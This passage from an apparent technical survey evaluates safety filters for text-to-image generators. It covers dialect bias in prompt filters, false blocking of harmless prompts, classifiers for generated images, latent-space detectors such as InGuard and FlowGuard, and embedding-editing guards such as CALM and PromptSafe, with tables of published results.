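Kim and colleagues were mainly interested in dialect. They had GPT-5.4 translate all 4,616 prompts into five varieties of English, and another model translate them back to check that the meaning had survived. The unguarded generator produced pictures of much the same toxicity from the dialect prompts, so the correct labels had hardly changed. This makes the experiment a fairly clean case of prompt shift. Recall and false positive rate (FPR), in per cent, were:

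| Variety | NSFW-T recall | NSFW-T FPR | Latent Guard recall | Latent Guard FPR | Moderation API recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| African American | 88.1 | 32.4 | 52.4 | 8.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 76.1 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 2.8 | 28.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1 | 21.3 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 69.4 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 73.2 | 8.0 | 41.7 | 6.5 | 25.4 |

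NSFW-T failed most clearly, blocking nearly half of the harmless prompts in Chicano English, almost three times the rate for the standard versions. The Moderation API instead missed more harmful prompts in every dialect than in the standard versions, although the increase for Indian English was not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues also describe Latent Guard as over-flagging harmful dialect prompts, which is odd because a filter should block harmful prompts. The concern is that African American English also raises the scores of harmless prompts, so the filter behaves as if its threshold were lower for those speakers. In Chicano English, however, Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts and blocked slightly fewer harmless ones.

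To test whether filters react this way to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until their CLIP embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so the 28-point jump for Chicano English must come from something more specific than unfamiliarity. The evidence is weaker for Latent Guard. In the African American English comparison, typos alone raised its false positive rate by 3.1 points, while the dialect raised it by 4.3.

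No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. A language model's version of a dialect may exaggerate its markers, so real speakers might see smaller or different effects.

Guards that alter the prompt's embedding instead of blocking the prompt can also do more damage to dialect prompts. PromptGuard adds a learned safety vector to the text embedding. By a rough measure based on how well the picture matched the request, it spoiled about 20 per cent of harmless standard prompts and between 40 and 50 per cent of harmless dialect prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion spoiled under 1 per cent in every variety, but it also left more than half of the unsafe images unsafe, so it may treat dialects evenly partly because it intervenes so little.

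To remedy this, Kim and colleagues retrained the language model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts, varying the share written in dialect. When the model was trained only on standard English, its false positive rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by 11.5 percentage points on average. The difference was about 0.1 points when dialects made up 1 per cent of the training data. At half a per cent it was 5.2 points, and drawing equally from all groups during training reduced it to 3.0, although the results varied widely between random seeds.

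It is encouraging that so few examples are enough, but the test was easy. The harmful prompts all came from one source and the harmless ones from another, and most of the retrained classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate. They may have learned to recognise the source, a shortcut Fomin found in classifiers for language-model prompts. One per cent of dialect data may not be enough for a filter for real users.

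### Other languages

NSFW-T and Latent Guard handle only English, so Kim and colleagues tested the Moderation API on German and Arabic. Its recall was 31.9 per cent in standard German, about the same as in English, and 24.1 per cent in Bavarian. In Arabic, recall fell from 27.7 per cent in the standard language to 25.2 per cent in the Egyptian variety. For German at least, recall fell more from the standard language to a dialect than from English to standard German. The false positive rate stayed below 0.5 per cent throughout.

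Many people mix languages within a sentence. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image-generator safety in the Global South, compared prompts that mix English with other languages to their all-English versions. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier for prompts, rated 2.13 per cent of all prompts unsafe in English but safe in the mixed version. For Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, the figure was 5.27 per cent. These shares look small partly because they are percentages of all prompts, including those the filter would have passed anyway. Perspective marked 74 per cent of the prompts as safe, so the 5.27 per cent is roughly a fifth of what it would otherwise have flagged.

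### Harmless prompts that get blocked

Lee and colleagues ran Latent Guard and GuardT2I on 3,000 COCO captions. Latent Guard refused 13.53 per cent of them and GuardT2I refused 32.87 per cent, returning black images. GuardT2I's better result on I2P came with more than twice as many wrongly blocked captions. A stricter threshold might also have improved Latent Guard's I2P result while making it wrongly block more captions.

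Kim and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3.8 per cent for Latent Guard, much lower than the 13.5 per cent in the other study. Both studies started from COCO captions, but Kim and colleagues reworded theirs as image prompts, and the studies may also have used different thresholds. The filter's false positive rate can vary with both the wording of the prompts and the threshold.

As in the earlier worked example with one unsafe prompt in a hundred, either rate would mean that most blocked prompts are harmless.

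Standard measures of image quality can hide this problem. CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches its caption, fell only from 33.42 without a guard to 33.20 with GuardT2I, even though a third of the captions produced no usable picture. Lee and colleagues explain that the score can cover only captions that the filter lets through. FID, which compares a whole set of images with a reference set, did get worse, from 32.34 to 38.71.

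SPOT rewrites risky prompts instead of refusing them. A language model proposes small edits and picks a version that scores as safe while staying close to the original. The generator draws the picture, and a vision-language model checks it. If the picture fails, the process starts again. In its developers' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT brought the share of flagged images down to 4 per cent on CoProV2 and 6 per cent on I2P, and it left 97.7 per cent of the COCO captions unchanged. For 3.6 per cent of prompts, SPOT used up its attempts and returned the last picture anyway.

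However, COCO captions are an easy test of whether SPOT leaves harmless prompts alone. The instructions for its language model require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, and the image check applies a similar standard. The boxer resting between rounds might not meet that standard, and harmless prompts like this one, which resemble unsafe ones, would be a better test than captions about kitchens and buses. *InGuard* (2026) takes a related approach, using a graded classifier to decide whether to block a prompt, make it safer or let it through to a later check.

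Developers of deployed generators face the same trade-off, and they occasionally report figures for it in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers an image generator built into a chat model. In thousands of synthetic conversations, filters on prompts and outputs avoided unsafe results in 96.9 per cent of cases and unnecessary refusals in 89.9 per cent. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the first figure by 0.6 points, to 97.5 per cent, but lowered the second by 6.9 points, to 83.0 per cent.

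OpenAI found similar performance on prompts from human testers. Both sets came from people or programs looking for failures, so the similar results are weak evidence of performance on ordinary wording. The company also tested a third set of prompts, meant to reflect real-world use.

OpenAI tested the whole safety system of both ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 on challenging prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For 2.5, it warned that the numbers do not represent how often such prompts arise in production. An operator cannot use these results to estimate how many harmful requests in everyday wording would get through.

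## Image classifiers and detectors inside the generator

A classifier that checks the finished image can catch a harmful picture however the user worded the request. But developers trained many of these classifiers on web photographs, and generated images differ from photographs in style, layout and fine texture. Some researchers have therefore trained classifiers on generated images, and others have built detectors that check the image while the model is still generating it.

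### From photographs to generated images

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight classifiers on real and AI-generated images. They used 158 keywords, such as "knife attacks", to search LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and Lexica, whose pictures come mostly from Stable Diffusion. Three team members labelled the results and removed images they could not judge, leaving 5,060 real and 5,086 generated images, about 40 per cent of them unsafe. Each unsafe image belongs to one of 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E. The safe images came from the same searches, so many are borderline, which makes the test harder than one whose safe images show unrelated subjects such as cats and dogs.

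Five of the classifiers are conventional networks that output a label: Q16, NudeNet, NSFW_Detector, MultiHeaded and SD_Filter, which is Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. The other three use the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues asked each of these models about every image three times, with different instructions, and took the majority answer.

They scored the classifiers by $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The score is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe images and most of the images it flags are unsafe. For sexual images, which every classifier except Q16 covers, the scores were:

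| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, both trained on real images, did worse on generated images than on real ones, while MultiHeaded, trained only on generated images, did better on generated ones. LLaVA's advantage on generated images was even larger than MultiHeaded's, so the source of the training images can't fully explain the differences.

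Q16 and GPT-4V cover the most categories of their respective types. Their scores were:

| Category | Q16, real | Q16, generated | GPT-4V, real | GPT-4V, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Harassment | 0.517 | 0.416 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Self-harm | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Sexual | – | – | 0.866 | 0.827 |
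| Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Illegal activity | 0.681 | 0.497 | 0.897 | 0.701 |
| Deception | 0.762 | 0.384 | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Political | 0.271 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| Health | 0.144 | 0.615 | 0.405 | 0.621 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.718 | 0.171 |

Generated images are not harder to classify in every category. The two classifiers were trained very differently, but their scores move in the same direction in all nine categories that both cover. Some of the difference in scores probably comes from what the two collections contain for each keyword. F1 also depends on the share of images that are unsafe, which can differ between the collections.

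Both classifiers made many errors on hateful images. Q16 missed more of them than GPT-4V did (30.6 per cent against 14.4), but GPT-4V wrongly flagged more safe images (42.5 per cent against 16.6). Both missed 58 of the same hateful images, including some with neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. GPT-4V's overall score was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues only asked whether an image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they included definitions of the harms.

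### Style, layout and small alterations

Qu and colleagues found that the generated images the classifiers got wrong often showed painted nudity or were grids of four or nine small pictures. To test these two features separately, they took violent and sexual photographs that NSFW_Detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each photograph into an oil painting at six strengths, and rebuilt it as grids of 4, 9 and 16 smaller pictures. After discarding cases where the content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations.

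The share of correct answers generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer, which suggests that style and layout matter. A drop alone would be weaker evidence, because the classifiers had been right about every original and an alteration could only lower the score. The sample is also small.

Qu and colleagues judged images by content regardless of style, but they acknowledge that it is an open question whether a painted nude is unsafe. An operator who permits artistic nudity would count some of these misses as correct.

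Qu and colleagues also slightly altered the pixels of correctly classified images. Random noise made almost no difference to the conventional classifiers, but alterations designed to mislead them did. Averaged over random noise and three kinds of designed alteration, the conventional classifiers were right on 30 to 51 per cent of real images and 29 to 44 per cent of generated ones. LLaVA's average fell from 73 to 67 per cent, while InstructBLIP's rose from 56 to 63 per cent. The conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images, so a smaller change may be enough to reverse their answer. The results on style and layout are more relevant to everyday prompts, which involve no designed alterations.

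### Training on generated images

Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 80 per cent of their images and named the result PerspectiveVision. During training, they varied the list of harms in its instructions and taught it to answer "safe" when an image's harm was not on the list. An operator can therefore choose which of the 11 categories to block.

They tested it on the remaining 20 per cent and on five outside datasets. One of these, the MultiHeaded set, contains generated images, and the others, including SMID, contain real ones. For comparison, they also trained small classifiers on CLIP's image features, using the same training images:

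| Classifier | UnsafeBench test images | MultiHeaded set | SMID | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers on CLIP features | 0.859 | 0.654 | 0.365 | 0.771 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.675 | 0.557 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.577 | 0.532 | 0.830 |

The small classifiers did best on images like those in their training data and much worse on SMID. PerspectiveVision generalised better, but its F1 score still fell by 0.17 on the MultiHeaded set. Its score of 0.790 on all generated images combined is partly due to familiar data, since many of those images come from the same searches as its training set. Over all six datasets, it leads GPT-4V by only 0.006.

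Fine-tuning also made LLaVA more resistant to small alterations. In the same tests, PerspectiveVision correctly classified 95 per cent of altered UnsafeBench images and 91 per cent of altered MultiHeaded images.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) also compared three classifiers with human labels, using 400 generated images. OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, agreed with the humans on 89.2 per cent of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5 per cent and SD_Filter on 59.0 per cent. SD_Filter may have scored low partly because it looks mainly for sexual content.

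### Checking before the image is complete

A detector that reads the generator's intermediate values can stop an unsafe image earlier than an image classifier can, which saves the remaining denoising steps.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small network to classify the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser predicts at one early step. Its average accuracy was 92.45 per cent, against 53 to 65 per cent for seven text filters. However, its training data consisted of 1,400 I2P prompts, all labelled unsafe, and 1,400 COCO captions, so the network may simply have learned to tell the two collections apart.

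InGuard, a system from Alibaba, checks the prompt, changes risky prompts and checks the latent. The prompt classifier averages the embeddings from the generator's own text encoder and passes the result through a small network, which grades pornography and gore from 0 to 5 and identifies five protected characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. The network is much smaller than a separate language model. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.8 to 6.6 per cent of harmless prompts, depending on the generator, compared with 8.0 per cent for the better of two external text classifiers.

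InGuard blocks the prompts with the highest grades and softens those with intermediate ones. To find which words to soften, it replaces each word in turn and measures how much of the prompt's embedding then lies outside the directions of a set of harmful concepts. Dividing this by the average for the other words gives a ratio $r_i$, and a high ratio suggests that word $i$ carried the harmful meaning. InGuard then mixes the word's original embedding $p_i$ with a version $\hat p_i$ that has the harmful directions removed:

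$$\tilde p_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat p_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-(1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the threshold. The parameter $\tau$ controls how gradual the change is and has separate values above and below the threshold. A word exactly at the threshold gets an equal mixture. SAFREE, by contrast, either replaces a word's embedding completely or leaves it unchanged.

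On the same set of flagged prompts, this edit made 30 to 68 per cent of the unsafe images safe, depending on the generator, compared with 21 to 58 per cent for SAFREE. It also distorted fewer harmless images (1.2 to 7.5 per cent, compared with 2.6 to 10.0 per cent). Even in the best case, about a third of the unsafe images stayed unsafe, so the check on the latent is important.

### The estimate of the clean latent

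InGuard's detector does not read the noisy latent directly. It reads an estimate of the clean latent, which is possible because InGuard's test models use flow matching, a form of diffusion in which the denoiser predicts a velocity instead of the noise. Training treats each latent as a mixture of noise and a clean latent,

$$z_t = t\,z_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,z_{\text{noise}},$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1. The velocity is $v = z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{noise}}$, so the estimate is

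$$\hat z_{\text{clean}} = z_t + (1-t)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the velocity predicted by the denoiser. If the prediction is exact, the noise cancels out and the estimate equals the clean latent.

Suppose one element of the latent is −1 in the noise and 3 in the clean version. At $t = 0.4$ its value is 0.6, and the true velocity is 4, so the estimate is $0.6 + 0.6 \times 4 = 3$. If the denoiser predicts a velocity of 3 instead, the estimate is 2.4. The same error at $t = 0.8$ gives 2.8, because less of the path remains. Checking later is therefore more accurate but saves less computation. InGuard checks after 44 to 50 per cent of the steps.

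The detector is an ordinary image network, ConvNeXt-Base, with its first layer changed to accept latents instead of pixels. Its training has two phases:

- In the first phase, a fixed copy of the original network receives photographs as pixels, while the new network receives the same photographs as latents. The new network learns to produce the same internal features as the fixed one. This needs no safety labels, and preparing an example is 48 to 139 times faster than generating an image.
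- In the second phase, the network learns from labelled latents that the generator produced in response to prompts. This teaches it the safety categories and adapts it from photographs to generated content.

The first phase helped most when labelled data were scarce, raising the average F1 score by 1.6 to 4.3 points with 5,000 labelled examples but by at most 1.0 point with 50,000. At the chosen step, the detector's F1 score was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of an image classifier run on the finished picture.

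### InGuard's results on five models

*InGuard* compares the whole system with a conventional pair of guards, a text classifier before generation and an image classifier after it. The test set has 10,000 prompts. The safety rate is the share of all requests that end in a safe image or a block. Benign disturbance is the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks or whose picture it noticeably changes. In per cent, the results were:

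| Generator | Safety, no guard | Safety, conventional | Safety, InGuard | Disturbance, conventional | Disturbance, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97 | 98.18 | 98.23 | 9.93 | 2.63 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66 | 98.76 | 98.78 | 10.63 | 4.52 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26 | 97.90 | 97.90 | 9.33 | 3.51 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72 | 97.02 | 98.59 | 10.05 | 2.81 |
| InternVL-U | 48.24 | 97.86 | 98.15 | 9.45 | 3.14 |

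InGuard's safety rate was between 97.9 and 98.8 per cent, about the same as the conventional guards', except on FLUX.2, where it was 1.6 percentage points higher. Its main advantage was cutting benign disturbance by 57.5 to 73.5 per cent. Part of that reduction may come from different blocking thresholds. The conventional text classifier blocked prompts from grade 3 for pornography and grade 2 for gore, while InGuard blocked only grade 5 for pornography and, on three of the five models, only grade 4 or 5 for gore. The comparison does not show how the two systems would perform if both blocked the same grades.

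The disturbance figures also leave out requests with a risky prompt but a safe picture. At the grades where InGuard starts to edit or block, its prompt classifier flagged 35 to 47 per cent of all requests whose unguarded image was safe. InGuard would have blocked some of these requests or altered their pictures.

### How general is InGuard?

*InGuard*, whose title describes it as a step towards a "generalized" guardrail, applies the same design to five quite different generators, but each has its own version of the guard. The prompt classifier depends on the text encoder, and the latent detector depends on how many channels the latent has and what they represent, so *InGuard* adapts the classifiers to each generator. Each generator also has separate settings for blocking gore, softening prompts and the denoising step at which the detector runs.

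These settings can change what a user gets. Suppose someone asks for a boxer bleeding from a cut above his eye, and the prompt classifier gives the prompt a grade of 4 for gore. InGuard would soften the prompt and try to generate a picture on Z-Image-Turbo, but would block the request on the other four models.

The training and test prompts also come from the same process. A vision-language model described images from the internet, and a language model added the protected characters to some of the descriptions. The developers kept all the prompts based on one image in the same half of the data and removed near-duplicates, so the test covers new scenes but not a new way of writing prompts. It includes no new harm categories, and *InGuard* leaves hate, privacy and unseen generators to future work. The results are good evidence that the design can be refitted to a new model, but they don't show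 how a finished guard would perform on a model it was not fitted to.

### FlowGuard and unfamiliar generators

Neither InGuard's developers nor FlowGuard's moved a complete latent detector to another model without refitting anything. FlowGuard came closer, because its classifier stayed unchanged. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, trained one classifier for several generators by first converting their different latents into small pictures. The conversion is a linear map,

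$$\hat x_t = W z_t + b,$$

which approximates the generator's own decoder but needs far less memory. The result is a blurred sketch of 128 by 128 pixels. A filter removes fine detail, most of which is noise at this stage, and the shared classifier judges what is left. Its training began with nearly finished images and gradually moved to noisier ones.

Each generator needs its own $W$ and $b$ because latent formats differ. Fitting them requires only pairs of latents and decoded images, with no safety labels. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 examples per model but found that 100 could be enough to give recognisable sketches.

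They trained the classifier on images from five generators and tested it on four others. At step 20 of 50, the results were:

| Generator | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five training generators (range) | 0.88–0.94 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Z-Image | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Protection carried over almost completely to Qwen-Image and Z-Image, but the classifier missed about a third of unsafe images from the other two models, even though the training set included related models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector will transfer well within a family of models.

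FlowGuard also scored much higher than three existing image classifiers on noisy, unfinished images, but the classifiers were not trained on these, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would do on finished images.

On all four unfamiliar generators, FlowGuard's precision stayed between 0.83 and 0.90, about the same as on the training generators. The classifier mostly missed more unsafe images rather than raising more false alarms. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed images, but an operator would need labelled images from the new generator to choose that threshold.

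## Guards that meet an unfamiliar category of harm

In category shift, a guard has to catch a new kind of harm, whereas a change of generator leaves the harms the same. Latent Guard did well on 145 new concepts, but only after Liu and colleagues had added them to its list. To catch an unlisted harm, a guard would need to have learned something that unsafe concepts have in common.

Many guards assume that a single representation of harm can cover different categories. SAFREE removes one set of directions from risky prompts, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from one text that names twenty kinds of harm. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested this assumption in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then built a guard that does not depend on it.

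### One subspace for seven harms

Park and colleagues used the seven categories of I2P: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. A language model supplied 30 terms for each category, such as "stabbing" and "armed conflict" for violence. Each term $s$ has an embedding $e_s$ of 768 numbers. For any group of terms, singular value decomposition finds the $k$ directions that account for most of the embeddings. These directions span a subspace and form the columns of a matrix $U$.

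Coverage is the share of an embedding's squared length that a guard like SAFREE would remove by deleting this subspace, averaged over a set of terms $P$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(P;U)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s\in P}\frac{\lVert U^{\top}e_s\rVert^2}{\lVert e_s\rVert^2}.$$

To measure transfer, Park and colleagues left out one category $c$, fitted a subspace $U_{-c}$ to the other six, and divided the coverage of the held-out terms $P_c$ by the coverage of the rest:

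$$\mathrm{HTR}(c)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P_c;U_{-c})}{\mathrm{Cov}(P_{-c};U_{-c})}.$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace covers the new category about as well as the old ones. In a hypothetical case where it covered 60 per cent of the familiar terms and 30 per cent of the self-harm terms, the ratio would be 0.5. In the experiment, the subspace covered far less of the held-out category than of the other six, and using more directions did not close the gap.

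Some of this gap would probably appear even without a new category. Park and colleagues fitted the subspace to the terms of the six familiar categories, so it would probably cover new terms from those categories less well too. In another test, they fitted two subspaces to separate sets of ten terms from the same unsafe category and measured the overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces. The overlap averaged only 0.56, compared with 0.62 for harmless categories, so the subspace depends a good deal on which terms are chosen.

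They also compared the categories with each other. The average overlap between two unsafe categories, such as hate and self-harm, was 0.028, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless subjects and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. But this measure would miss any quality that all unsafe terms share, such as a general unpleasantness, because it first subtracts each category's average embedding.

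Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which scores every term along a single direction, to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones like "mountain" and "teacher". It caught 94.5 per cent of unsafe terms that were absent from its training data, but those terms belonged to the categories it was trained on.

### Narrow edits and wide edits

The same classifier wrongly flagged 3.4 per cent of ordinary harmless terms but 27.0 per cent of safety-adjacent ones. The safety-adjacent terms, such as "boxing" and "sparring session", came from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. "Bleeding" and "skinning" appear on both the unsafe and the safety-adjacent lists, so a classifier that is given only single terms cannot label them correctly on both. A full prompt would provide at least some context.

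Deleting a harm is harder than detecting it. One direction can be enough to tell two groups of terms apart, but a deletion has to remove whatever would lead the denoiser to draw the harm. To estimate how many directions that involves, Park and colleagues calculated the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_l\sigma_l^2},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the amount of variation along direction $j$. If ten directions carry equal amounts, the effective rank is 10. If one direction carries nearly everything, it is close to 1. A single unsafe category had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven together had 187.

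Once the average is subtracted, 30 terms can vary along at most 29 directions, and 210 terms along at most 209. Both effective ranks are fairly close to these limits, so they may reflect the length of the lists as much as the nature of the harms. They are also slightly inconsistent, because by this formula seven categories of effective rank 22 could reach only about 160 when pooled. It still seems clear that a subspace of a few directions would miss much of what the 210 terms mean.

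Deleting more directions can raise coverage of an unfamiliar harm, but coverage also measures the damage to harmless terms. If a deletion removes a share $q$ of an embedding's squared length, the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is $\sqrt{1-q}$. With $q=0.3$ the similarity is 0.84, and with $q=0.6$ it is 0.63. A large change is the aim for "stabbing", but it would make a harmless term such as "boxing" lose meaning.

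Park and colleagues found that deletion changed the unsafe terms most, the safety-adjacent terms next and the ordinary terms least. The order was the same when they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary each term kept. Deleting more directions did more damage to the safety-adjacent terms and began to affect the ordinary ones. The pattern also appeared in two other text encoders, T5 and a larger version of CLIP. An operator must therefore choose between a narrow edit, which misses new harms, and a wide one, which distorts the picture of the boxer.

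This analysis covers only single words and short phrases in the text encoder, not images. The denoiser might draw the same gore from two distant embeddings, or a large change in an embedding might not affect the image. The results suggest where a guard is likely to fail, but they can't be converted into an unsafe rate. Park and colleagues propose studying the denoiser's internal representations next.

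### CALM's paired terms

CALM, short for Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation, replaces the single subspace with 210 pairs of terms. Each pair links an unsafe term to a harmless one, such as "shooting" to "photography" and "combat" to "competition". For a prompt with embedding $x$, CALM calculates a margin for every pair,

$$m_i=\cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the unsafe term's embedding and $b_i$ the harmless one's. A positive margin means that the prompt lies closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the margins into one score per category, in which the largest count most, and corrects the prompt for up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt alone.

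The correction uses the average difference between unsafe and harmless terms in a category, scaled to length 1. This gives a direction $q$ from the safe side to the unsafe side. CALM checks each token's embedding $h$, and if $q^{\top}h+0.05\lVert h\rVert$ is positive, it makes the smallest change that brings this sum to zero:

$$h^{*}=h-\big(q^{\top}h+0.05\lVert h\rVert\big)\,q.$$

Suppose a token has length 1 and a component of 0.2 along $q$. CALM subtracts 0.25 along that direction, which leaves −0.05, just on the safe side. When a prompt matches several categories, CALM looks for the smallest change that satisfies all of them.

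CALM also intervenes during the first 30 per cent of the denoising steps. It compares the denoiser's predictions for the unsafe and harmless terms, then removes the part of the prompt's guidance that points towards the unsafe terms.

On 379 prompts from I2P, CALM reduced the average unsafe rate over the seven categories from 37.8 to 15.9 per cent, the lowest of the guards tested. It was most effective against sexual and shocking content. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, classified the images and counted even weak or ambiguous signs of harm, so these rates are not comparable with those from NudeNet or Q16. When Gemma 3 classified the images instead, CALM still had the lowest average, but the average for a strengthened version of Safe Latent Diffusion was only slightly higher.

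CALM's pairs cover the same seven categories as this test, so it says little about new harms. A test on ViSU, which has 20 categories, comes closer:

| Guard | Average unsafe rate on ViSU |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| SAFREE | 20.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 18.0% |
| CALM | 11.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.0% |

Safe-CLIP, a retrained version of the CLIP encoder, had an advantage because its developers trained it on other ViSU data. CALM, SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion all started from the seven I2P categories, so CALM's lead over the other two probably comes from its method. But the test had only ten images per category, and CALM's lead over Safe Latent Diffusion is 13 images out of 200. Several ViSU categories, such as nudity and blood, also fall within the original seven.

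Park and colleagues held out a harm category when they tested the subspace, but not when they tested CALM. CALM makes no correction when a prompt describes a harm that resembles none of the listed unsafe terms. It is best seen as a way to handle listed harms with less damage, not as a solution for unlisted ones.

In a small test with 30 adversarial prompts, a guard that deleted one pooled subspace had an unsafe rate of 45.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for CALM. CALM's rate was also 6.7 per cent when it corrected for all seven categories instead of at most three, and its pictures matched the prompts only slightly less well. The pairs therefore seem to matter more than the selection of categories. Their exact wording matters less, since CALM worked about as well with a quarter of the pairs, or with pairs written by other language models.

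CALM barely changed image quality on ordinary COCO captions. It was designed mainly for safety-adjacent prompts, but the evidence from finished images for these prompts consists of a few examples. Park and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially optimised prompts and attackers with full access to the guard remain difficult, and that the pairs and the judge may have biases or blind spots. They recommend using CALM as one of several layers of protection.

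### PromptSafe and five new types of harm

The guard PromptSafe seems to transfer much better than the geometry would suggest. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected unsafe prompts in four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a safe prompt with a similar meaning. They kept 572 pairs in which the two prompts were similar enough and the rewrite produced a safe image. PromptSafe had no examples of the new category, whereas Xue and colleagues gave their method a few.

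The guard consists of learned vectors that the generator places in front of the prompt's embedding. For each pair, training compares three of the denoiser's noise predictions: $\epsilon_m$ for the unsafe prompt, $\epsilon_s$ for the safe rewrite and $\tilde\epsilon_m$ for the unsafe prompt with the learned vector in front. The main part of the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert\tilde\epsilon_m-\epsilon_s\rVert^2-\lVert\tilde\epsilon_m-\epsilon_m\rVert^2+M\big).$$

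One part of the loss reaches zero once the guarded prediction is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by a margin $M$. Another part penalises any change the vector makes to the prediction for the safe rewrite. Both parts compare predictions, so training needs no example images.

Jing and colleagues trained one vector per category and used all four together. A small classifier estimates each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the generator multiplies the vectors by that score, so the guard has almost no effect on clearly harmless prompts.

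They tested PromptSafe on the four training categories and on five types of I2P prompt that they had left out: self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment. PromptGuard, an earlier guard of the same kind, needs images as well as text for its training. The shares of unsafe images were:

| Prompts | No guard | PromptGuard | PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four training categories | 38.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
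| Five new types from I2P | 14.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% |

PromptSafe removed 94 per cent of the unsafe images in the familiar categories and 86 per cent in the new ones. This is a small loss, but the new categories overlap with the familiar ones. "Shocking" means almost the same as "disturbing", and pictures of self-harm are often violent or disturbing. Jing and colleagues give one figure for all five new categories, so a strong result on shocking images could hide a weak one on hate.

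The choice of detector makes the test easier still. Jing and colleagues used MultiHeaded, whose five classes are the four training categories plus hateful images. Self-harm, harassment and illegal activity have no class of their own. A picture of a drug deal with no blood or weapons could therefore count as safe with or without the guard, which may be one reason the unguarded rate was only 14.5 per cent. The test mainly shows that PromptSafe can suppress familiar kinds of unsafe picture when the prompts come from less familiar categories. This result is useful, but weaker evidence than the phrase "unseen categories" suggests.

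Jing and colleagues trained the small classifier on harmful prompts and COCO captions, so it may have learned only to recognise captions. The guard would then activate on I2P prompts whatever their subject, and it should also worsen images for unusual harmless prompts. But on T2I-Eval, whose content and style differ from the training data, the CLIP score fell only from 26.74 to 26.30. Harmless prompts about surgery or boxing would be a harder test.

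### When one correction works against another

A more direct way to test transfer is to apply a guard for one category to prompts from another. *When Safety Collides*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, reports such an experiment with Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a collection made for testing video generators. NudeNet judged the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 those from the violent ones. The unsafe rates were:

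| Keywords given to the guard | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
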